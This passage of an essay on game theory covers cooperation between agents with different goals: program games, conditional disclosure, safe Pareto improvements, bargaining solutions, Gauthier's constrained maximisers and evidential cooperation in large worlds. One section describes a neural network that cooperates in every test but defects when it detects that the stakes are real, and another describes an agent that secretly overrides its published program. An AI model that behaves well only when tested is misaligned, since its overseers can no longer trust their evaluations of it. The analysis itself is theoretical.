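Agents in contact can tell each other what they want, although they may have reasons to lie or keep quiet. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) studies program games in which each player has private information. A player's program determines how the player acts and whether to reveal this information, and both can depend on the other players' programs. A player can withhold the information but can't falsify it.

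In their example, one country offers another a share of a disputed territory, and the two go to war if the second country refuses. Only the second country knows whether its army is strong. Inspectors could confirm that the army is strong, but they would also discover which of two places is the country's weak point, and the first country could then attack there. Without the inspection, the first country wouldn't risk an attack, because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. A strong country therefore keeps the inspectors out. If the first country thinks the second is unlikely enough to be strong, it offers too little for a strong country to accept, and they fight.

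Conditional disclosure removes the obstacle, because the second country can submit a program that admits the inspectors only if the first country's program is committed to the agreed division and to leaving the weak point alone. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a version of Tennenholtz's theorem for such games. In equilibrium, the players can reach any attainable payoffs that give each player, whatever its private information, at least the lowest payoff the others could force on it. Players who submit the intended programs reveal their information to one another and carry out the deal. They reveal nothing to a player who submits a different program, and they punish it. If players couldn't verify what others told them, the deal would also have to give nobody a reason to lie, which would rule out some efficient deals.

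Suppose that Clippy and Stapley each have two equally likely goals, and that help aimed at the wrong one achieves nothing. Then m is 1/2, and they need d to be above 2/3. Verifiable disclosure would raise m to 1 and lower the threshold for d to 1/3. But isolated agents cannot send the information, check it, or withhold it until the other commits. They have no incentive to lie about their goals, because they cannot mislead each other, but each still doesn't know which goal the other has.

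Disclosure is difficult even for connected agents, since a program's source code may reveal the information its owner wants to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest placing copies of the agents in a sealed box where they can read each other in full. The box would delete its contents if a copy tried to pass on anything that another agent's program had refused to disclose.

### Several acceptable bargains

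Agents that know each other's goals perfectly can still fail to cooperate if more than one bargain would suit them both. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) illustrates this with two people whose meeting takes place only if their AI assistants choose the same time slot.

| Choices | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff |
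|---|---|---|
| Both choose Slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Both choose Slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Both choose Slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| They choose different slots | 0 | 0 |

Each player submits a program that can read the other's. Player 1 might expect player 2 to submit a program that chooses Slot 2 unless the other program is "always Slot 1", in which case it chooses Slot 1. This would be sensible for player 2, who would get their favourite slot against any flexible program and still get a meeting against "always Slot 1". But if player 1 expects this, player 1 should submit "always Slot 1".

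Suppose player 1 thinks that player 2 has submitted the conditional program with probability r and "always Slot 2" otherwise. Submitting "always Slot 1" then has an expected payoff of 3r. Against any other submission, player 2's program plays Slot 2, so player 1 earns at most 1. Player 1 should therefore submit the stubborn program, "always Slot 1", whenever r is above 1/3. If player 2 reasons in the same way, both submit stubborn programs and get 0. They would also get 0 if both submitted conditional programs, because each gives way only to a stubborn program.

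DiGiovanni and colleagues call the clash between the stubborn programs a subjective equilibrium. Each program is the best choice given what its player believes about the other, but those beliefs can be wrong. The programs are not in Nash equilibrium, since either player could have got 1 by accepting the other's slot. Subjective equilibrium naturally describes isolated agents because they never find out that their beliefs were wrong.

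### Safe Pareto improvements

One response is to leave the players' demands alone and change what happens when the demands clash. Oesterheld and Conitzer's idea of a safe Pareto improvement is a change to the players' programs that never leaves anyone worse off, whatever programs they started with, and sometimes leaves someone better off. For example, two parties who would otherwise go to war over territory could instruct their representatives to hold a lottery, in which each side's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war.

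DiGiovanni and colleagues build such improvements from programs that renegotiate. Each contains a default program, such as "always Slot 1", and a rule for replacing bad outcomes with better ones. It then takes these steps:

1. Read the other program and check that it also renegotiates. If it doesn't, run the default program against it.
2. Work out what the two default programs would do against each other.
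3. Check whether both programs' rules replace that outcome with the same improvement.
4. If they do, play one's part in the improvement. If not, play the action that the default program chose in step 2.

If both players default to their own slots and both rules replace a clash with Slot 3, each player gets 1 instead of 0. In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, a program could default to defection and replace mutual defection with mutual cooperation. Two such programs would cooperate with each other, and each would defect against DefectBot, so d would be 1.

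An agent needs the other program's code for the first three steps, to recognise a renegotiator, run its default and compare its rule. Without the code, the improvement is no longer safe. Suppose player 1 chooses Slot 3 in the hope that player 2 will too. If player 2 would have insisted on Slot 2, player 1 gets 0 either way. But if player 2 would have accepted Slot 1, player 1 loses a payoff of 3.

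Players who can read each other's code have little reason to refuse renegotiation. If the other program doesn't renegotiate, the player's default program plays as before, and if it does, the outcome can only improve. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that a player never expects to do worse by being willing to renegotiate, provided the player is certain that no other program will punish that willingness itself.

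The players may still disagree about the improvement, since player 1 would like a clash to lead to Slot 1 and player 2 would like it to lead to Slot 2. To reduce this conflict, DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program list several outcomes it would accept, with the list depending on the other program's list. If the lists overlap, a fixed rule picks an efficient outcome from the overlap.

Suppose player 1 lists only Slot 1. It can safely add Slot 3 for cases where it would otherwise get 0. Player 2 gets 1 from Slot 3, the same as from Slot 1, so the addition gives player 2 no new reason to refuse Slot 1. Adding Slot 2 would be riskier, because player 2 might then drop Slot 1 from its own list. If both players add Slot 3, each gets at least 1.

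In general, this method guarantees each player the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome. The proof assumes that each player is certain the other won't respond to such additions by withdrawing something the player wanted. The guarantee is modest, since Slot 3 gives the players a total of 2, compared with 4 for either of the others, but DiGiovanni and colleagues show that no higher guarantee is possible in general. In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma the guarantee is useless, because the lowest payoff in an efficient outcome is the −1 that a lone cooperator gets, which is worse than the payoff from mutual defection.

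### Agreeing without predicting the default

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) considers players who can sign binding agreements but disagree about what would happen without one. The example is a version of Chicken, in which each player can dare or swerve. If one dares and the other swerves, the one who dares gets 5 and the other gets 1. If each expects to be the one who dares, neither will accept a coin toss between these two outcomes, because each would average 3 instead of 5.

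The remedy is a "token game", in which the players write "dare" or "swerve" on slips of paper and reveal them at the same time. They commit beforehand to act on the result in a way that produces better payoffs.

| Moves | Original payoffs | Token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Player 1 dares, player 2 swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Player 1 swerves, player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
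| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every token payoff is half the original plus 2.5, so each player's incentives stay the same, and a player who expected to win the original game should expect to win this one. Yet every outcome is better than the corresponding original outcome for at least one player and worse for neither. To produce the payoffs of 5 and 3, player 2 concedes, a third action it would never normally choose. Conceding gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing, and player 1 then transfers 3 to player 2 as compensation.

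The argument assumes that players treat two games with the same structure in the same way. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) uses assumptions of this kind to compare games without predicting how anyone will play them. Isolated agents could rely on the same assumption, since it requires no contact, but they lack the means to change the game. Sauerberg and Oesterheld require joint commitments, an exchange of slips and, in this example, a payment. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) uses commitments that players can verify afterwards, but isolated agents cannot verify anything about each other even then.

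### A common exchange rate

Unlike the people arranging a meeting, agents in separate universes don't need to choose matching actions if their goals are additive, as Treutlein assumes. What one agent does for another then has the same value whatever the others do, so a disagreement about the bargain need not destroy all the gains.

Agents that spend only on their own goals can miss gains from trade. In one of Treutlein's examples, Alice has 10 units of resources and Bob has 5. Alice's utility is the total amount the two of them spend on her goal. Each agent's spending on Bob's goal has diminishing returns, so an agent that spends x on it adds √(2x) to his utility. If each spends everything on their own goal, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets about 3.16. If they instead each spend one unit on the other's goal, Alice still gets 10 but Bob gets about 4.24, because the first unit Alice spends on his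 goal produces far more than the last unit he was spending on it.

Such exchanges remain possible until both spend the same amount on Bob's goal. If Alice spends 3 on it and Bob spends 0.7, Bob gets 3.63. If they spend 1.85 each, the total and Alice's utility stay the same, but Bob gets 3.85.

Treutlein proves a general version of this. The agents can reach a Pareto optimum, an outcome that nobody can improve on without making someone else worse off, only if they all maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's utilities. The weights act as an exchange rate between, say, paperclips and staples. In the example, an agent who counts a unit of Bob's utility as worth w units of Alice's will spend w²/2 on Bob's goal. Spending 3 and 0.7 corresponds to weights of about 2.45 and 1.18, and the difference between these weights causes the waste.

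The theorem requires smooth trade-offs, which the standard Prisoner's Dilemma lacks because it has only two actions. In that game, anyone who gives the other player's utility more than a third of the weight they give their own will cooperate. Players with weights of 0.5 and 0.9 would therefore both cooperate and lose nothing by having different weights.

### Choosing the weights

Utilities have no natural common scale, so one of Oesterheld's proposals is to rescale each agent's utility to have the same variance across the possible outcomes before adding them. Treutlein objects that this can leave someone worse off than with no compromise. In his counterexample, player 1 can do the standard favour of giving up 1 so that player 2 gains 3. Player 2 can't offer anything in return, since its only alternative action harms them both. The two utilities already have equal variance, so maximizing their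 sum requires the favour. Player 1 therefore loses 1, and won't take part if it foresees this.

Treutlein prefers the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the players' gains over what they would get without an agreement. It leaves no player worse off than having no agreement, and it doesn't depend on units, so Clippy can count single paperclips or boxes of a hundred. It also follows from a few plausible axioms, including that if some players' payoffs stay fixed and the others renegotiate among themselves, they should arrive at the same result. With Alice and Bob, each spends about 1.85 on Bob's goal, which gives Alice 11.3 and Bob 3.85.

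Because the solution is simple and well motivated, agents looking for a fair compromise might settle on it independently. It could then be a focal point, an option that people choose because they expect others to choose it. Treutlein acknowledges that this argument rests on psychological plausibility and that no equilibrium analysis supports it. One alternative is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives players gains in proportion to the most each could gain. It would have Alice and Bob each spend about 2.0 on Bob's goal.

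Treutlein leaves open how much agents would lose by choosing different solutions. In this example they would lose very little. Suppose each acts on the efficient bargain they like best among those that leave the other no worse off than with no deal. Alice then spends 1.25 on Bob's goal, and Bob spends 2.5 on his own goal and the rest on Alice's. Alice gets 11.25 and Bob gets 3.82, almost as much as under the Nash solution. Equally stubborn players in the meeting example would get nothing. But this calculation assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's resources and utilities exactly, and that both are willing to trade.

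### What happens without a deal

The Nash solution measures gains from a disagreement point, the outcome if there is no agreement. That point is hard to define for isolated agents, because they have no negotiations that could break down. An obvious choice is the outcome when each agent pursues its own goals in its own universe. Another is Nash's threat point, where each player chooses what it would do without an agreement in order to improve its bargaining position.

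The choice can decide who benefits. In one of Treutlein's games, both players get 3 in the Nash equilibrium. One of them can threaten an action that would lower its own payoff to 2 and the other's to −3. Measured from that threat, the bargaining solution gives the threatening player 4.75 and its victim 2.5, so the victim would have been better off with no agreement. (Treutlein's printed figures for this solution, 5.5 and 2.75, are the gains over the threat point.)

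Treutlein suspects that threats matter even less to isolated agents than to ordinary negotiators. Nobody can deliver a threat to another universe, and a rational agent might refuse to give in anyway. But an agent that works out the result of a hypothetical negotiation has to decide whether the imagined negotiators can threaten each other. Treutlein leaves that question open.

### Groups that would do better alone

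With more than two agents, some may prefer a bargain that includes fewer of them. Treutlein describes three players who each get 3 if they pursue their own goals. Players 1 and 2 can help each other efficiently, and can also help player 3, who has little to offer them. Under the Nash bargaining solution, players 1 and 2 each get 4.33, while player 3 gets 5.67 and pursues only its own goal. If players 1 and 2 cooperated only with each other, they would get 5 each.

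That game has a stable alternative, in which players 1 and 2 trade and player 3 keeps its 3. Another of Treutlein's examples has no stable solution if every player must get at least what it would have had without cooperation. Without a compromise, the players get 5, 5 and 15, because player 3 benefits when the other two pursue their separate goals. A compromise among all three could give them 6, 6 and 17. But players 1 and 2 also share a goal, and by pursuing it they could get 8 each, leaving player 3 with 5. A bargain that satisfied all three would have to give them at least 8, 8 and 15, which is impossible.

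Treutlein proves that with additive goals, a stable outcome always exists if a group considering leaving has to allow for the efficient compromises least favourable to it that those outside it might adopt. In the second example, player 3 therefore can't count on the 15 it would get if nobody cooperated, since the other two might well cooperate without it.

Connected agents could find out which groups were forming, but an isolated agent would have to work out which group its counterparts were likely to favour and whether that group would include agents like itself. It could do its full part in the wider compromise and get nothing back because the agents it was helping had settled on a compromise among themselves.

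### Bargains that need a shared coin

Some bargains require the players to randomise together. A fair solution to the meeting problem is to toss one coin to choose between Slots 1 and 2, which gives each player 2 on average. If each player tosses a separate coin, they choose the same slot only half the time and average 1, no better than Slot 3.

Shared random numbers can also matter for punishment. Cooper and colleagues describe three pirates with 30 pieces of gold. If all three cooperate, they get 10 each. If only one defects, he gets 14 and the other two get nothing, unless they each hire a lawyer, in which case all three pirates get 9.

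Suppose pirate 1's program defects with probability 3/4, depending on a private random number. The other two programs simulate it using their own random numbers, so each simulation shows a defection with probability 3/4, independently of the other simulation and of what pirate 1 actually does. If each program hires a lawyer whenever its simulation shows a defection, both do so only 9/16 of the time, and pirate 1 averages 10.75, more than it would get by cooperating. With a shared random sequence, both simulations would show a defection exactly when it happened, and the two programs could punish it together. Cooper and colleagues prove that without a shared sequence, no simulation-based programs of this kind can keep all three pirates cooperating. DiGiovanni and Clifton's disclosure programs also need a shared signal, so that the chains of simulations all stop at the same point.

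Isolated agents with additive goals usually don't need a shared source of randomness. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so an agent's expected payoff depends on how often each of the others helps, not on whether they help at the same time. Agents with non-additive goals, such as raising average well-being across all universes, might need to randomise jointly. DiGiovanni and Clifton point out that players with no trusted source of random numbers could all use the same natural source. Agents in different universes can't do this, because they can't observe the same event. They could all calculate the digits of π, but they would have to independently choose the same digit and the same way of interpreting it, and each could check which digit favoured its own side before choosing.

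## Whether the inspected code decides what the agent does

Even if Clippy had a complete copy of Stapley's program and knew exactly what Stapley wanted, it would still need a reason to think that the program controls Stapley's machines. In a program game this doubt cannot arise, because a referee runs the submitted programs. Cooper and colleagues build the referee into their definitions as a function that runs a program on its inputs and returns the output. That output is the player's action, so anyone who has read the program has read the code that determines the action.

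Few real agents have such a referee. Duclaux and colleagues say that the "programs" in these games could stand for model weights, company bylaws or constitutions as well as software, but directors can ignore their company's bylaws. Even an accurate copy of an agent's program may not settle what the agent does. The agent's owner may be able to switch it off and act in its place. The agent may respond to something the reader doesn't have, such as a stored memory or a private message. Someone may alter the program after the inspection. If the reader has only a description of the agent, that description could also be wrong.

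Self-modification stops a reader from predicting a program from its code only when the modification depends on something outside the file. If a program is written to replace a certain line of its code and then continue, a reader who knows all its inputs can still work out what the new version will do. The reader cannot do this if the program will rewrite itself in response to next week's news.

In Cooper and colleagues' games with shared random numbers, each program also receives a hidden input, its own private random numbers. No general procedure can decide whether a program's output depends on these private numbers, so the simulations check whether the program reads them at all and return a special symbol if it does. The other programs can then punish the program that read them. This works because the rules of the game list every input a program can have.

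### An override that nobody can see

Suppose Alice faces Bob's FairBot, but Bob ignores his program and defects with a fixed probability v. Bob then cooperates with probability 1 − v if Alice's program provably cooperates, and never if it defects. The dependence d is therefore 1 − v, and Alice should cooperate if v is below 2/3. When v is 0.2, for example, cooperating is worth 1.4 to her and defecting is worth 0.

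More generally, if Bob's program would give a dependence of d₀ on its own, an override that is equally likely whatever Alice does reduces it to

d = (1 − v)d₀

An occasional override therefore does limited damage, but Bob chooses how often to override. If Alice's program cooperates because of what it found in Bob's file, he gets 2 by letting his own program run and 3 by overriding it. Alice cannot see the override, so he gains 1 every time, however often he has done it before. He therefore does best by always overriding (v = 1), which leaves Alice with no reason to cooperate. She has the same incentive, so both end up with 0, although each has published a program that would have cooperated. Duclaux and colleagues' theorem covers undetectable deviations of this kind.

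Bob gains only 1 by using the override, so a fine of more than 1 would stop him. A high enough chance of discovery might also stop him. If Alice discovers the override in time with probability λ and defects in response, Bob's expected payoff from using it is 3(1 − λ), which is no better than 2 once λ is at least 1/3.

### Players whose plans may leak

The same threshold applies to translucent players, who have no programs but believe that others might learn of a change of plan. In *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, Halpern and Pass contrast them with players in a program game, where everyone knows everyone else's plan.

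Capraro and Halpern work out the condition for the Prisoner's Dilemma. A player who intends to cooperate believes that the other player will cooperate with probability β. The player also believes that if they switch to defection, the other will notice with probability α and defect in response. With the standard payoffs, the two options are worth

cooperate: 3β − 1

switch to defection: 3(1 − α)β

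The difference is 3αβ − 1, so d is αβ. If the player is sure that the other intends to cooperate (β = 1), α has to be at least 1/3, as before. If β is 0.8, α has to be at least about 0.42. If β is below 1/3, even a leak that is sure to happen (α = 1) isn't enough, because a leak can only take away cooperation that the player would otherwise have received.

Halpern and Pass also ask what rational players might do if they can hold any belief about how others would respond to a change of plan. Such players can rule out an action only if its best possible payoff is lower than the worst possible payoff of some other action. Cooperating yields 2 at best and defecting yields 0 at worst, so they can't rule out cooperation. They can't rule out defection either. Which one a player should choose depends on what they believe about leaks.

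Capraro and Halpern say the belief doesn't have to be true, because what the other player would really do makes no difference to their results. They suggest that people learn to expect others to detect their plans in everyday life, where faces and gossip do give plans away, and then bring this expectation to anonymous experiments, where it is arguably inappropriate. In support, they cite findings that liars overestimate how easily others can detect their lies, and that pictures of watching eyes make people more generous and less likely to drop litter.

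They also use leaks to explain an experiment by Shafir and Tversky, in which 90 per cent of people defected when they knew the other player's choice but only 63 per cent did when they didn't. Someone who knows the other player's choice has no leak to fear. Superrationality would explain the result equally well, since your own choice is no longer evidence about the other player's once you know it. The two explanations have very different consequences for Clippy. Its plans cannot leak to another universe, so if people cooperate only because they expect leaks, their behaviour gives Clippy no reason to cooperate.

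### Gauthier's constrained maximisers

The philosopher David Gauthier had made a similar argument about dispositions in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He compared two types of agent. A straightforward maximiser does whatever is best for itself on each occasion. A constrained maximiser is willing to cooperate, even when defecting would benefit it more, if it expects enough cooperation from others to do better than if everyone defected.

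Mintoff (1993), in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, sets out Gauthier's argument for becoming a constrained maximiser. Suppose everyone can see everyone else's disposition, and a share r of the population is constrained. Everyone defects against a straightforward maximiser, who gets 0. A constrained maximiser gets 2 from others of its kind and 0 from the rest, for an average of 2r, so being constrained is better whenever there are other constrained maximisers. Mintoff points out that this argument assumes that dispositions are fully visible and that only two are worth choosing between.

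Gauthier later replaced full visibility with translucency. According to Koons (1994), in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*, this means each agent has a reasonably good chance of identifying another's type. An agent is then more likely to be taken for a constrained maximiser if it really is one.

We can work out how good the chance must be with the standard payoffs. Let m be the probability that a constrained maximiser cooperates with another of its kind, and e the probability that it mistakenly cooperates with a straightforward one. The average payoffs are

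constrained: 2rm − (1 − r)e

straightforward: 3re

and being constrained is better when m/e is greater than 1 + 1/(2r).

| Constrained share of population (r) | m must exceed e by a factor of |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.5 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 25% | 3 |
| 10% | 6 |

In a population split evenly between constrained and straightforward maximisers, with m at 0.8 and e at 0.3, constrained maximisers average 0.65 and straightforward ones 0.45. If e rises to 0.5, the constrained average falls to 0.55 and the straightforward average rises to 0.75. Straightforward maximisers therefore have good reason to imitate constrained ones, so e is no more likely to stay fixed than the probability of Bob's override.

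Binmore (2006) rejects the claim that people can reliably signal their strategic dispositions, an idea that game theorists call the Transparent Disposition Fallacy. He notes that Darwin considered the idea in his book on the expression of the emotions and rejected it for much the same reasons as game theorists.

The calculation also holds everyone else's disposition fixed while one agent chooses its own. Mintoff reports the objection that this is inconsistent, because Gauthier expects agents to allow for one another's responses when choosing actions but not when choosing dispositions. Franssen (1994) argues in *Constrained maximization reconsidered* that the case for constraint may apply only to a single actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers.

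Even with perfect visibility, two constrained maximisers might not cooperate. Mintoff observes that if each will cooperate only if it expects the other to, both may wait and neither will move. Defining a constrained maximiser as an agent that cooperates with constrained maximisers would be circular. One proposed remedy is to look for a separate trait, such as a readiness to return a favour when moving second. FairBot avoids the same problem through Löb's theorem, but it has to read the other program first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes programs by Peter Danielson that approximate constrained maximisation and cooperate with their own copies. It also notes that some pairs of conditional programs never produce a move, such as one that copies its opponent and one that does the opposite.

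An agent may also need to know how its counterpart treats third parties. Koons considers people who accept only fair bargains, which discourages others from demanding unfair ones. Free riders can exploit them by benefiting from this deterrence while still dealing with people who make unfair demands. He proposes refusing to deal with free riders as well, with anyone who deals with free riders, and so on. To follow this rule, an agent would have to recognise a series of dispositions, each defined by how it responds to the one before.

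### From a good disposition to the act itself

A visible disposition to cooperate has its effect when the other player sees it, so the agent may already have secured the benefit by the time it has to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes Hume's example of two farmers who could use each other's help, one whose corn is ripe today and one whose corn will be ripe tomorrow. The first farmer would gladly promise to help tomorrow in return for help today. But if helping has the standard payoffs, once he has been helped he gets 3 by breaking his promise and only 2 by keeping it. The second farmer foresees this and doesn't help, so both lose their harvests.

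According to MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?*, Gauthier holds that it is rational to acquire the cooperative disposition and that, once an agent has it, it is rational to act on it. Parfit's *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001) tests the second claim with two people on a desert island who can see each other's dispositions. One becomes disposed to carry out threats, hoping to enslave the other, who sensibly becomes disposed to ignore them. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. If acting on a rational disposition is always rational, the second should refuse, even though he will die. Gauthier once accepted this conclusion but later revised his view.

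An agent trying to predict another needs to know what the other will do, even if the question of what rationality requires here stays open. An agent might sincerely adopt a cooperative policy, come to agree with Parfit, and abandon the policy just when following it would leave the agent worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that transparent agents may do better if they can form irrevocable "action protocols" instead of simply following whatever intentions they have at the time.

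Koons points out that Gauthier's argument assumes people can alter their own decision procedures. He adds that an agent could get roughly the same effect by changing what it values, so that it strongly dislikes breaking the constraint. With the standard payoffs, a dislike worth more than 1 would be enough. But an agent that can install a constraint or a dislike can perhaps also remove it. Self-binding therefore works only if the agent can change itself now but not later, or if something outside the agent holds it to its policy.

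### Programs too complicated to read

Cooper and colleagues prefer to run the opponent's program because an inspector with every parameter of a large neural network may still be unable to prove what it will do. But a run shows only what the program does with the inputs it receives.

In a program game that is enough, because the simulating program can imitate the real inputs. Cooper and colleagues' programs also hide that a simulation is taking place. They give each simulated program the shared random sequence with some initial numbers removed. The simulated program can't determine how many were removed, so it can't behave well in simulations and badly in the real game.

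Someone who tests a real agent seldom knows exactly what inputs it will face, but the tests can still be informative if the real situation is drawn at random from the same source as the tests. A program that defects in 1 per cent of cases has only about a 5 per cent chance of passing 300 random tests without defecting, so passing them all is good evidence that a program defects in less than 1 per cent of cases.

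This reasoning fails if the tester picks the inputs and the real one differs from all of them. Twenty yes-or-no features give more than a million possible inputs, and 300 tests cover about 0.03 per cent of them. A network could cooperate in every test and defect whenever the input has a feature that none of the tests included, such as a sign that the stakes are real. To rule this out, the tester would have to know something about how the network reaches its decisions, which the tests were supposed to make unnecessary.

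Testing still removes the programs that defect openly. Suppose 50 per cent of programs cooperate whenever the player does, 30 per cent always defect, and 20 per cent cooperate in tests but defect in the real game. The first group makes up 71 per cent of the programs that pass, so d is 0.71 and cooperating is worthwhile. More tests of the same kind would not raise that figure. If the first and third groups swapped sizes, d would be 0.29 after any number of tests.

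### Binding oneself without a witness

Isolated agents cannot run even these tests on each other. Clippy can inspect only its own model of Stapley. That model may describe the wrong program, or it may describe the right one but omit an owner, a memory or a change of mind that will override the program.

A defender of acausal trade could reply that advanced agents are likely to have stable dispositions. Agents that keep abandoning their plans may not last long, and a civilisation that values reliability might make its policies hard to change. If so, a general theory of such agents could predict their actions quite well.

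An agent can bind itself without contact with the other player. Stapley could build a paperclip factory that nobody, including Stapley, can stop. Stapley could also ask its neighbours to fine it more than 1 if it defects. Capraro and Halpern note that people may cooperate because they fear that their own social group, not just the other player, will find out what they did. Stapley's neighbours could similarly enforce its promise to Clippy without knowing anything about Clippy.

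It is harder to see why Stapley would want to bind itself. In Gauthier's argument, an agent adopts the constraint because others then treat it better. If nobody can tell the two types apart, m equals e in the formulas above, and a constrained maximiser does worse than a straightforward one by e, however common each type is. This argument therefore gives Stapley no reason to adopt the constraint, and gives Clippy no reason to expect that Stapley has done so.

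Stapley might reliably cooperate for purely local reasons, because its neighbours could see what it was like, and Clippy might predict this correctly. But d stays at 0 if Stapley would cooperate whatever Clippy did. Clippy would have a reason to cooperate only if Stapley were bound to a conditional policy, such as making paperclips only if Clippy makes staples, and had some way to judge whether the condition held. The unstoppable factory ensures that Stapley follows its policy, but it gives Stapley no information about Clippy.

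Self-binding is more useful if similar reasoning already connects the two agents' choices. Suppose the dependence between their initial decisions is 0.6, but each has an independent 50 per cent chance of reconsidering later and defecting. From Clippy's side v is 0.5, so d is only 0.3 and Clippy should defect. If Clippy could be sure that Stapley was bound, d would return to 0.6 and cooperating would be worthwhile. Stapley likewise needs Clippy to be bound. Neither can see whether the other has bound itself, so each would have to treat its own decision to do so as evidence that the other, with quite different goals, has made the same decision.

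## Whether similarity creates enough correlation between agents with different goals

Clippy is probably not the only paperclip maximiser in a large universe. If its decision to make staples is evidence about what Stapley will do, it is also evidence about what other paperclip maximisers will do, and each one that switches to staples reduces the number of paperclips. Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) therefore requires a correlation between the decisions of agents with different goals that isn't much weaker than the correlation between those of agents with the same goal. The model of ECL described earlier assumes this correlation.

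### Copies, allies and trading partners

An exact copy of Clippy in another universe reasons as Clippy does and also wants as many paperclips as possible everywhere. The FAQ *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* says that influence over exact copies makes no difference to what an agent should do, because copies share its values. That is true if copies are the only agents involved, since Clippy and its copies already want the same thing from each other. But in a trade with Stapleys, copies that follow Clippy's decision also give up paperclips, so the decision to trade sacrifices more paperclips in total.

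Other agents may share Clippy's values and its way of making decisions without being copies. *Humans do acausal coordination all the time* gives voting as an everyday example. A single vote almost never changes the result of an election, but many people reason that if they stay at home, similar people who share their views probably will too. This kind of correlation can make voting worthwhile. But the voters already wanted the same result, so they aren't trading anything.

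Gains from trade require agents who have different goals from Clippy but make decisions the same way, and it isn't enough for their choices to match Clippy's. A commenter on *Request for input on multiverse-wide superrationality (MSR)*, whose title uses an older name for ECL, wanted a measure of similarity other than correlation, because someone who always cooperates is perfectly correlated with CooperateBot. The dependence d already accounts for this case, because d is 0 against a program that cooperates whatever the other player does.

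### Two values of d

Let d₁ be the dependence of another Clippy's choice on Clippy's own, and d₂ the dependence of a Stapley's choice on Clippy's own. Suppose there are N other Clippies and N Stapleys. With the standard payoffs, each additional Stapley that cooperates adds 3 to Clippy's goal, and each additional Clippy that cooperates subtracts 1. If Clippy cooperates instead of defecting, its expected utility changes by

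−1 + N(3d₂ − d₁)

| d₁ (Clippies) | d₂ (Stapleys) | Change with 10 of each | Change with 1,000 of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 2 | 299 |
| 0.03 | 0.02 | −0.7 | 29 |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | −2.5 | −151 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | −4 | −301 |

In the second row, both dependences are very weak, but a large enough number of agents makes cooperation worthwhile. This supports the FAQ's claim that small influences on many agents add up. The losses also add up, and in the last two rows they grow faster than the gains, so a larger universe makes cooperation worse. With very many agents, only the ratio of d₂ to d₁ matters, and it has to be above 1/3 for cooperation to be worthwhile, as in Treutlein's model with two equally common types.

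If Stapleys outnumbered Clippies, the trade would be more attractive to Clippies but less attractive to Stapleys, because each Stapley's decision would be evidence about more agents who would give up staples and fewer who would give up paperclips. Finnveden's *Asymmetric ECL* shows that these effects cancel if one side can adjust how much it gives. In his example, Alice wants paperclips and can make a paperclip for $6 or a staple for $1. Bob wants staples, and either item costs him $6. Alice can therefore give Bob six staples for each paperclip she gives up, while Bob can only exchange one for one.

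Suppose Alice and Bob are the only agents, and each one's decision to take part raises the probability that the other does by 0.1. For each paperclip Alice gives up, she needs Bob to make more than ten in return, but Bob won't make more than 0.6, so they can't trade. Now suppose there are huge numbers of agents in each position, and a decision to take part raises the probability by 0.2 for others of the same kind and still by 0.1 for the other kind. Alice gains if each Bob makes more than two paperclips for each one an Alice gives up, and Bob gains if he makes fewer than three, so a deal is possible. If there are twice as many Bobs as Alices, a deal that benefits both is still possible, but the acceptable range becomes 1 to 1.5.

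Let r be the ratio of d₂ to d₁ as Alice sees it, r′ the corresponding ratio for Bob, and b and b′ the benefit each can provide per unit given up. Finnveden's condition is then

r × r′ × b × b′ > 1

In the example this is 0.5 × 0.5 × 6 × 1, or 1.5. The number of agents doesn't appear, but the derivation assumes that everyone agrees on how many there are of each kind. If Alice and Bob each thought their own kind was twice as common as the other, Alice would want more than four paperclips and Bob would offer fewer than 1.5. Finnveden notes that agents could disagree in this way if they treat their own existence as evidence, which also contributed to Armstrong's double decrease.

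Finnveden expects r × r′ to be below 1 in all reasonable situations, because agents generally have more influence over those who resemble them. One of the two ratios could still be above 1. For example, someone might expect to influence the average AI system more than the average human because they think that few humans use evidential decision theory but many AI systems will. But those systems would then expect little influence over humans.

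### Why correlation may follow values

DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, doubts that ECL should affect what humans and early AI systems do, and thinks the same probably goes for advanced superintelligences. He sketches a model of decision-making in which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. If they are over three times as correlated, cooperation at the standard payoffs is a mistake. If they are over ten times as correlated, cooperation is also a mistake in Clippy's original problem, where an agent gives up one item to provide ten.

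*Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* (Jim Buhler, 2023) gives a fairly simple reason to expect such a difference. If two agents' decisions are linked, the link probably comes from a common origin, such as shared genes, experiences or architecture. That origin probably also shaped their values. An agent's correlated counterparts will therefore tend to have values like its own, and they won't be a representative sample of all the agents willing to cooperate.

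Buhler compares this with the evolution of animals. Two animals that look and behave exactly alike usually have a common ancestor, and convergent evolution is a much rarer explanation. He also asks whether Alice after lunch is more likely to decide like Alice before lunch or like a stranger from elsewhere in the multiverse who accepts superrationality but has no common origin with her. Most people would choose the earlier Alice, who has the same values.

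Oesterheld argued that agents with different goals could share a decision theory. Buhler accepts this but thinks it is far from enough to link their decisions. The agents must also process information in similar ways and have compatible evidence about whether their decisions are linked. He thinks even two versions of the same person might not meet these conditions, since someone's response to an argument can depend on their mood or on who presents it.

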